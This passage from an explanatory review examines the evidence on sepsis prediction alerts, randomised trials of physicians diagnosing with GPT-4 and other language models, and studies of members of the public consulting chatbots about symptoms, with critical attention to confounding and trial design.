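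False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, depending on the hospital system. This positive predictive value was about twice that of the old version. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a setting chosen at one hospital may not work at another.

Even these figures understate the burden, because they count each patient once. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the new version in two ways on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, from the last eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an area under the curve of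 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. The researchers then tested, for every hour, whether a high score in the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight, which is closer to the question a nurse faces when an alert appears. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, barely above chance. An early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. However, the hospitals in the study had not trained the model on their own patients, and it might have done better if they had.

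### TREWS and the three-hour comparison

All of these studies measured how the models performed alone. The best-known evidence on patient outcomes comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to Scientific American, clinicians at five hospitals used it over two years in more than 760,000 encounters. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how, at one of the hospitals, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. TREWS prompted clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis.

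Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues published the mortality results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, a restriction that excludes the most redundant alerts. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After they adjusted for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

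Every patient in the study had an alert, and the study compared prompt responses with late or absent ones. It therefore does not support Popular Science's report that the system "reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent". Clinicians who respond promptly to an alert probably do other things promptly too, which could also reduce deaths.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the alert is useless, and 500 patients are on well-staffed wards and 500 on overstretched ones. The well-staffed wards confirm 80% of alerts within three hours, and 13% of their patients die. The overstretched wards confirm 40% within three hours, and 21% of their patients die. Among the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 94 die (15.7%). Among the other 400, 76 die (19.0%). The difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the study, even though the alert had no effect. Adjustment would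 remove the difference only if the records included a measure of how overstretched each ward was.

The patients may also differ. Doctors confirm sepsis faster when its signs are typical. Patients with unusual signs may be confirmed late and also be harder to treat, which would make the alert look better than it is. But if staff hurry to the sickest patients first, the true benefit could be larger than 3.3 points. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, raises the basic objection that nobody randomised the clinicians' response.

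It is still plausible that TREWS saved lives, because clinicians saw the alerts before treatment began and earlier treatment could reduce deaths. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients whose alerts clinicians never saw.

Saria founded Bayesian Health to develop the system. In May 2026 the company announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, the first continuous AI monitor for sepsis to be cleared. In September it announced that Medicare had approved a new-technology add-on payment, which gives hospitals extra money for using the monitor. Medicare's payments for mammography software had also come before good evidence that patients benefited.

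### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Few studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts have measured real-world results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of systems for emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies had done so, and only one of the three was randomised. In that trial, at a single hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

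An early randomised trial tested the addition of a machine-learning alert to the existing sepsis detector in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, between December 2016 and February 2017. Mortality was 9% with the new alert and 21% without it. But the trial had only 142 patients, so the difference was between about 6 deaths and 16. A few deaths either way would have changed the conclusion, and no later trial has come close to halving mortality.

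Epic's model also went through a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland before its 2022 revision. Doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department saw the warning for only some patients. Among 598 patients, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the warning group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial measured the speed of treatment, although Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presented it as showing that such systems alert clinicians before symptoms become visible. The model had predicted sepsis badly in Michigan, but it still sped up care in Cleveland, where the warning also went to a pharmacist who could help get the antibiotics to the patient.

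*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested a system for clinicians who already suspected sepsis. It paged them when a patient was at risk of not getting the full set of recommended treatments and tests within three hours. Among 1,377 patients, 22.7% received the full set with the pages and 17.1% without them. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without them.

The recommended care may still be useful, because the pages changed the care of only 5.6% of patients. Even if full care halved the risk of death for each of them, overall mortality would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, and a trial would need more than 200,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably. The clinicians' suspicions were also uncertain, since cultures found no bacteria in more than two thirds of patients. An alert that speeds up antibiotics for everyone under suspicion will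 also speed them up for many people who do not need them.

Studies without randomisation can reach such numbers, but they have trouble separating the effect of an alert from the effects of other changes in a hospital. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. Before adjustment, the odds of death were 5 to 12% lower in the later period in every group. Three of the groups had introduced sepsis screening, one of them with a paper tool. After the researchers allowed for the existing downward trend, the fall remained statistically significant in two of these three.

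The strongest evidence that an alert can reduce deaths comes from SCREEN, a trial that began in October 2019 in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes an alert rule based on qSOFA, a bedside score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert used no machine learning. The record system notified the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team of possible sepsis, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge the message.

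SCREEN was a *stepped-wedge* trial, a cluster-randomised trial in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. All 45 wards spent the first two months without visible alerts, then another five wards switched them on every two months. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the software also ran in wards still waiting but hid its alerts from staff. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose clinicians saw the alert with those whose clinicians did not, which the TREWS study could not do.

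The alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, with an adjusted relative risk of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that clinicians who saw an alert were also more likely to order lactate tests and intravenous fluids. This could explain the fall in deaths. If 3 in 100 ward patients would otherwise die, a 15% reduction prevents about one death for every 220 patients screened. Critical Care Reviews notes that even a small absolute effect can matter across a whole health system, but that hospitals must weigh it against complications from antibiotics and the burden of false alarms.

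In a stepped-wedge trial, alerts are mostly off early and mostly on later, so any other change during the trial can look like an effect of the alert. The COVID-19 pandemic arrived a few months after this trial began, and the hospitals turned some wards over to COVID-19 patients. The researchers adjusted for the calendar period and for COVID-19, but no adjustment can fully account for a disruption that large.

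The comparison group also matters. SCREEN's control wards had no electronic sepsis screening, whereas the San Francisco units already had a detector and the clinicians in the paging trial already suspected sepsis. A crude rule can help more on an ordinary ward, where a nurse may look after many patients and nobody is expecting sepsis. SCREEN did not test whether a more accurate model would save more lives on such wards than its alert, which used three bedside signs and required two people to acknowledge a message.

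## Physicians using language models on written cases

A sepsis alert reaches a nurse whether or not she wants it. A language model assistant usually waits for the doctor to ask, so she decides whether to consult it, how much of the case to type in and what to do with the answer. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised trials to find out how well doctors do when they have this choice. Most of these trials used vignettes rather than real patients. (A trial in Kenyan primary care is an exception.)

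### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known of these trials in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they recruited 50 American physicians, of whom 24 were residents and 26 had finished their training. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases.

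The cases came from the 105 that Berner and colleagues had used in 1994 to test four diagnostic programs. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers chose six that covered a range of diseases, avoiding very simple and extremely rare cases. They also replaced terms that would give the answer away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

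For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, then chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Of the 19 points available, 15 were for the list of diagnoses and findings, and only 4 were for the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts that would affect a patient.

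The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is less than half a point on the 19-point scale. Physicians with GPT-4 also had 1.9 times the odds of giving a final diagnosis that was at least partly right, though this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). The trial found no clear benefit, but it was designed to detect a gain of 8 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller one that was still useful.

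The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each of the six cases. Its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but with only 18 answers from the model, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

### The researchers' prompt and the physicians' questions

Physicians with access to a model that scored 92% scored only 76%, partly because they used it differently than Goh and colleagues did. The researchers wrote and revised their prompt in advance, following published advice on how to explain a task to a language model. They then entered each case in full, along with the questions the physicians had to answer.

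The physicians had no training in writing prompts and spent about nine minutes on each case. Nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. The saved transcripts show that all 25 tried it, though they were free to use it however they chose. If a physician asks only what causes fever and a lacy rash, the model cannot take account of the kidney tests she left out. She may also have settled on a diagnosis before asking. If the model gives a different one, she has a few minutes to decide which is right and write the answer herself.

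Physicians with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Slowness, which had put doctors off MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, was therefore not the problem here.

The scoring probably also favoured the model. GPT-4 can fill every box with a complete answer in seconds, while a physician in a hurry may write only a few words. In the later trial of management decisions, longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. The model's lead may therefore overstate how much better it was at diagnosing the patients.

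### Management decisions

Decisions about a patient's care often have no single right answer. Suppose a scan happens to reveal a 2-centimetre lump in a patient's lung. The doctor might arrange a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, schedule one for later if the health system follows patients up reliably, or repeat the scan if the patient does not have long to live.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, tested physicians' decisions about patient care. Ninety-two physicians had an hour to work through five cases based on real patients, with new information given in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those with only conventional resources scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the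 same as the physicians who used it.

Physicians with GPT-4 spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. The gain was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time and 3.7 points after they adjusted for the length of the answers. The researchers suggest that consulting the model may have prompted physicians to pause and think about the patient, and propose that future trials include a group told to stop and reconsider without a model. Friedman's 1999 study of Iliad and QMR also lacked such a group.

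The scoring gave no penalty for wrong answers, so a physician could gain points by adding the model's suggestions to her own without deciding between them. The researchers separately rated the answers for potential harm, and neither group was clearly safer. They judged harm highly likely from 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and moderately likely from 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it.

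The trials are weak evidence that GPT-4 helped with management but not with diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher in the diagnosis trial and 6.5 points higher in the management trial. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a difference between these gains at least this large about one time in five. The management trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and on those the physicians with GPT-4 scored 12 points higher.

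### Changing how physicians use the model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better-designed workflow could close the performance gap between GPT-4 and its users. They gave 70 physicians the same six cases from the 2024 trial and used the same scoring rubric.

This time the physicians used a customised version of GPT-4 that took them through fixed steps. The physician pasted in the whole case, and she and the model each analysed it. The model then produced a table showing where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, then saw the model's analysis and revised their answers.

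Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second. They scored 75% with conventional resources, and the model alone scored 87%.

The trial had no separate group that worked without AI. The 75% is the score for the first answers of the physicians who later revised them. Those physicians knew they would get another chance, which could have made them less careful, but they did about as well as the unassisted physicians in the 2024 trial. Some of their improvement from 75% to 82% may have come simply from looking at the case again.

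Seeing GPT-4's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, a ratio of more than four to one. With Iliad and QMR, users gained the correct diagnosis about twice as often as they lost it. The studies counted different things, but the comparison suggests that GPT-4's advice was easier to use well.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2024 to the new way of working, because the model alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but more of the physicians in the later trial had used AI before, and a member of the research team showed each group how to paste in the whole case. The demonstration might explain much of the gain, since it prevented physicians from leaving out facts the model needed.

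The order of the steps also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered her answers first, but only 3% of the time when the model went first. The model often repeated the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them. A second opinion that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less likely to reveal one she missed.

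Another approach is to train physicians to use the model. Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan gave physicians a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to check the answers. In a randomised trial, physicians who used GPT-4o (a later version of GPT-4) after the course scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for physicians who had only conventional resources. This gain is more than four times the one in the management trial. However, no group used the model without taking the course, so the training's contribution is unknown. The physicians without the model also scored low, which left more room for improvement.

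### Deliberately wrong advice

The course taught physicians to question the model's answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether they did. They randomly assigned 44 physicians who had taken the course to two groups and gave each physician six cases, with ChatGPT advice they were free to ignore. One group saw advice without errors. For the other, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

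Physicians who saw only correct advice scored 84.9%, and those who saw some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 28 points lower.

This is strong evidence of automation bias, even in physicians who had been taught to look out for errors. But the trial does not show that they would have done better without the model, because every physician had advice. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good model's would be. If it were wrong in 10% of cases and each error lowered the score for that case by the same 28 points, the average score would fall by about 3 points. Real errors may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones, however.

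KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk on this line of research, concludes that the central challenge is now how using the models affects physicians' reasoning, rather than the models' accuracy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, also found signs of over-reliance. It tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient, which is closer to an ordinary consultation than a written case is.

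### Faster diagnosis without better accuracy

Prof. Valmed is a language model assistant for medical use that European regulators have cleared for sale. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. The physicians worked on three published cases of uncommon inflammatory diseases, such as Cogan syndrome, which damages hearing and sight. Only about a quarter specialised in rheumatology, the field that covers these diseases.

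| | Prof. Valmed group | Conventional resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

Neither difference in accuracy between the groups of physicians was statistically significant. Unlike in the 2024 trial, the assistant alone was no better than the physicians at ranking the correct diagnosis first, so even physicians who worked with it perfectly could have improved little on that measure. The assistant saved physicians nearly two minutes per case.

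The trial also shows why the comparison group matters. Physicians assigned to Prof. Valmed listed the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases before consulting it, and a before-and-after study would have reported a gain of 11 percentage points. But physicians who used conventional resources did just as well, so the assistant mainly replaced a slower search for the same information.

The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used Prof. Valmed. Their average confidence in their diagnoses went from 39% to 57%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 17 to 24 percentage points. An overconfident doctor may stop looking for other explanations or skip a test that would have revealed a wrong diagnosis.

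Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a randomised trial of medical students working on rheumatology cases. Students with a language model were more accurate than those with conventional resources, but they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other group. The assisted students also outperformed the model alone, which few assisted groups have done. Students may have had more to gain than qualified physicians, as they did with Iliad and QMR. They may also have used the extra time to check the model's output.

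### The average effect

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians were on average 0.20 standard deviations more accurate with a language model (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29).

A gain of 0.20 standard deviations would move a physician from the middle of the unassisted group to about the 58th percentile. Scores in the 2024 trial had an expected standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the gain would be about 3 points. This small effect could matter across millions of patients if it also occurred in ordinary care, but most physicians would probably not notice it in their own work.

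Friedman and colleagues had found a gain of the same size with Iliad and a larger one with QMR. Their participants first answered without any help, whereas in many of the recent trials the unassisted physicians could search the internet, so the language model had to improve on what physicians could do with that access. QMR's larger gain therefore does not mean that it gave better advice than GPT-4.

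The benefit also varied widely between studies, so the average of 0.20 is a poor prediction for any particular assistant and group of users.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review in *npj Digital Medicine*, used stricter inclusion criteria and found only ten peer-reviewed studies. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on accuracy. Physicians with a language model were an estimated 1.59 times as accurate, but the confidence interval of 0.08 to 32.74 is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

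The review reports a gain of 4.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12) in overall scores for diagnosis and management, again from two studies. Combining the 2-point gain in the 2024 trial with the 6.5-point gain in the management trial, using a standard method, produces exactly these figures. The estimate therefore almost certainly comes from those two trials and is not additional evidence that assistance works.

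Wang and colleagues also calculated a *prediction interval*, the range where the effect in a new setting is likely to fall. It runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Two trials are too few to estimate well how much results differ from one setting to another, so a hospital considering such a tool cannot yet predict its effect from these data.

### Stronger models

The models have improved greatly since most of these trials. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. They published the final version in *Science* in April 2026.

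One of their experiments used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers scored the diagnoses at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). In early emergency cases, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, compared with about 50 to 55% for physicians (Rock-Torcivia, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, 2026). In a separate task, o1 received a perfect score for its clinical reasoning in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for fully trained physicians.

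Emergency records are a more realistic test than vignettes, because staff write them to care for patients rather than to test a diagnostician. But the staff had already questioned and examined the patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat language models as an additional opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients during their care.

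Microsoft's MAI-DxO, described in *Science* in October 2026, also has to decide what information to collect. It uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians who suggest diagnoses and choose the next question or test. The system updates its hypotheses and plans after each result (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). In the main test, it worked through 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, starting each with a short summary and receiving further findings from another program only when it requested them.

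MAI-DxO made the correct diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Generalist physicians did so in 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches and in 22% when they could not, according to a 2026 report by the Korean news site iNews24. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

In an earlier version of the comparison, published in 2025, Microsoft reported scores of 85.5% for MAI-DxO and 20% for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, as they would in practice. The new comparison partly addresses this objection. Ordinary references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, more than language models did in most of the assisted trials, but the physicians still scored far below MAI-DxO. A remaining problem, which iNews24 attributes to the technology site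 TechCrunch, is that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult.

The systems now available are therefore much more accurate on their own than the GPT-4 models that physicians used in most of the assisted trials. How much this helps patients depends on how much of the model's advantage carries over into their physicians' decisions. The table gives a rough measure of that share for the trials in which the model scored higher than unassisted physicians.

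| | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone | Share of the model's lead gained by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management trial, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

Suppose a new model scored 100% on the cases from the 2024 trial, instead of 92%. If physicians using it still gained only 11% of its lead over physicians working without it, their score would rise by less than 1 point. If they gained 83%, as physicians in Everett's study did when they saw the model's analysis first, their score would rise by nearly 7 points. These shares are uncertain, especially the 11%, but they show why the benefit of a better model can depend heavily on how physicians use it.

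As models improve, wrong advice becomes rarer, so physicians who follow the model make fewer mistakes on average, and those who overrule it are more likely to be wrong. This strengthens the case for relying on the model, and some people now ask whether physicians should have the final word. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, because a physician who has seen the model be right a hundred times has less reason to check the next answer.

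The failures seen in the 2024 trial could also occur with a much stronger model. Physicians might still leave out important facts, or reject a correct diagnosis because they had already settled on another. A stronger model might reduce these problems by requesting the missing facts, as MAI-DxO does, or by explaining more convincingly why the physician is wrong. Researchers would have to test this with physicians using the system, which the MAI-DxO study did not do.

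The study did not measure what happened to patients either, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. The program that supplied the findings answered from a written case, but a real patient may misremember when the pain began or not mention a drug she takes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess to study the system with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

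## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

Physicians who consult a language model know roughly which facts matter and can often recognise a poor suggestion, but members of the public may be unable to do either. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Nearly half of the 63 had followed the advice, and about a fifth had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines.

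People with symptoms want to know what might be wrong and whether they need care. The second question usually matters more. For example, a man with chest pain does not need to know the cause before he goes to an emergency department.

### Online symptom checkers

Before chatbots, people could use *symptom checkers*, websites and apps where users answer questions about their symptoms and get a list of possible causes and advice on how soon to see a doctor. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of *self-triage*, the decision about whether and where to seek care. Symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, depending on the app and the study. Language models did so in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and people without medical training in 47.3% to 62.4%.

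Many symptom checkers were no better at triage than the people they were supposed to advise. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 American adults judged how urgently 45 written cases needed care and were right 60.9% of the time. The 15 symptom checkers tested on the same cases averaged 58%, and most participants did better than all but five of them.

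The language models in the review recognised 94% of the non-urgent cases that needed a doctor but only 11% of the cases that people could safely treat at home, compared with 36% for laypeople. The models' scores were close to the 100% and 0% that a program would get by always recommending a doctor's appointment. None of these studies had patients describe their symptoms to the language model themselves.

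In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured what people did with the advice. They gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 cases that real patients had written about their own symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home. They were then randomly assigned to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the more accurate symptom checkers, and chose again.

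| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases that needed a doctor but were not emergencies | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases suitable for treatment at home | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Both groups took a second look at the case, so that alone cannot explain the 11-point gain among Ada's users. In an earlier test, Ada had given the correct answer in 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so its users gained roughly two thirds of what they could have gained by always following its answer. The improvements on emergencies could be due to chance, because few participants had an emergency case.

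Nearly all of the difference between the tools came from minor problems. After reading ChatGPT's answer, even fewer people realised they could look after themselves. In separate interviews, one participant had been fairly sure a problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Several people who found the advice confusing decided to see a doctor quickly. An unnecessary appointment is a much smaller mistake than a missed emergency, but millions of them would noticeably increase a health service's workload.

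(The article also counts how often participants followed correct advice, but these counts conflict with its other results. It has 170 people in the Ada group who were wrong at first and then received correct advice, when only about 141 people in that group were wrong at first.)

The researchers had typed the symptoms into both tools, so participants could not leave any out. Participants only had to read the answer and decide whether to believe it.

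### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people talk to the chatbots themselves. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* after an earlier version in 2025. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom worked through one or two of ten scenarios, imagining that they had the symptoms at home. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

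Participants chose one of five levels of care: looking after themselves, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers. Each scenario included some irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what was important.

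One group used the language model GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
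|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average of three) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | below about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's 48% is an upper limit calculated from its odds of naming a relevant condition. Those odds were 1.76 times the odds for people with a chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). People with a chatbot were therefore clearly worse at naming what might be wrong, but they were about as good at deciding where to seek care. All the groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended.

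The drop from 94.9% to below 34.5%, the study's most striking result, exaggerates how much accuracy fell when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances to be right. On the level of care, where participants and models each had to pick one option, accuracy fell by about 12 points or a little more when people used the models.

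Adam Mahdi, the senior author, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but that "people struggle to get useful advice from it". That describes the results for identifying conditions well, but it is less accurate for the level of care, which the models got wrong in more than four cases out of ten even when given every fact. Better communication alone could not have made these models reliable guides to whether someone needed an ambulance.

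### From the scenario to the final answer

Bean and colleagues saved the conversations, so it is possible to see how much information was lost before the model made its suggestions and how much was lost afterwards.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
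| The participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The average fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 from the second to the third. Command R+ did worst of the models on the full scenarios and best in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Even success in conversation, then, did not predict how many relevant conditions users would name.

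The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine added nothing. Those nine are 30% of the conversations, which is close to the 26-point drop, but the sample is too small for the match to mean much.

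Some participants asked questions that narrowed the conversation. A person with gallstones who asks "Could this be related to stress?" invites an answer about stress, and the model may never mention gallstones. One participant withheld information to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

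Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. This is not surprising, since people generally ask a chatbot because they can't tell which condition fits their symptoms. Some relied on the chatbot's manner, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a few noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and redirected it.

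Physicians using GPT-4 also scored well below the model alone in the 2024 vignette trial, and they had the medical knowledge to judge its answers, which most members of the public lack.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Companies usually test medical chatbots without any users, because this is quicker and cheaper. Bean and colleagues checked whether two such tests would have predicted the results of their own study.

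They first took 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams, choosing those that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. Their scores had little relation to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions and its users scored below 20%. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it skips both of the points where participants lost information. (For some scenarios there were very few questions, only six for tinnitus, so part of the mismatch is probably noise.)

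A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play a patient. It seems like a better substitute because it has to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people using the same models.

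The test with simulated patients barely showed which scenarios cause people trouble. That information could have made it useful even though it was always too optimistic. If simulated patients were a perfect guide, people would score about 10 points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher. People actually scored only 2 to 3 points higher for the level of care, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two scores.

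Simulated patients also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real people given the same scenario wrote different messages and reached different decisions. Developers could instruct a simulated patient to be forgetful or to ask leading questions, but they would first need conversations with real people to find out what patients forget and how often.

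### Scripted symptoms and replaced models

The participants were reading about an illness they did not have. A real patient knows how bad the pain is and can answer questions the scenario does not cover, but she may also be frightened or too ill to type much. The bias could therefore go in either direction.

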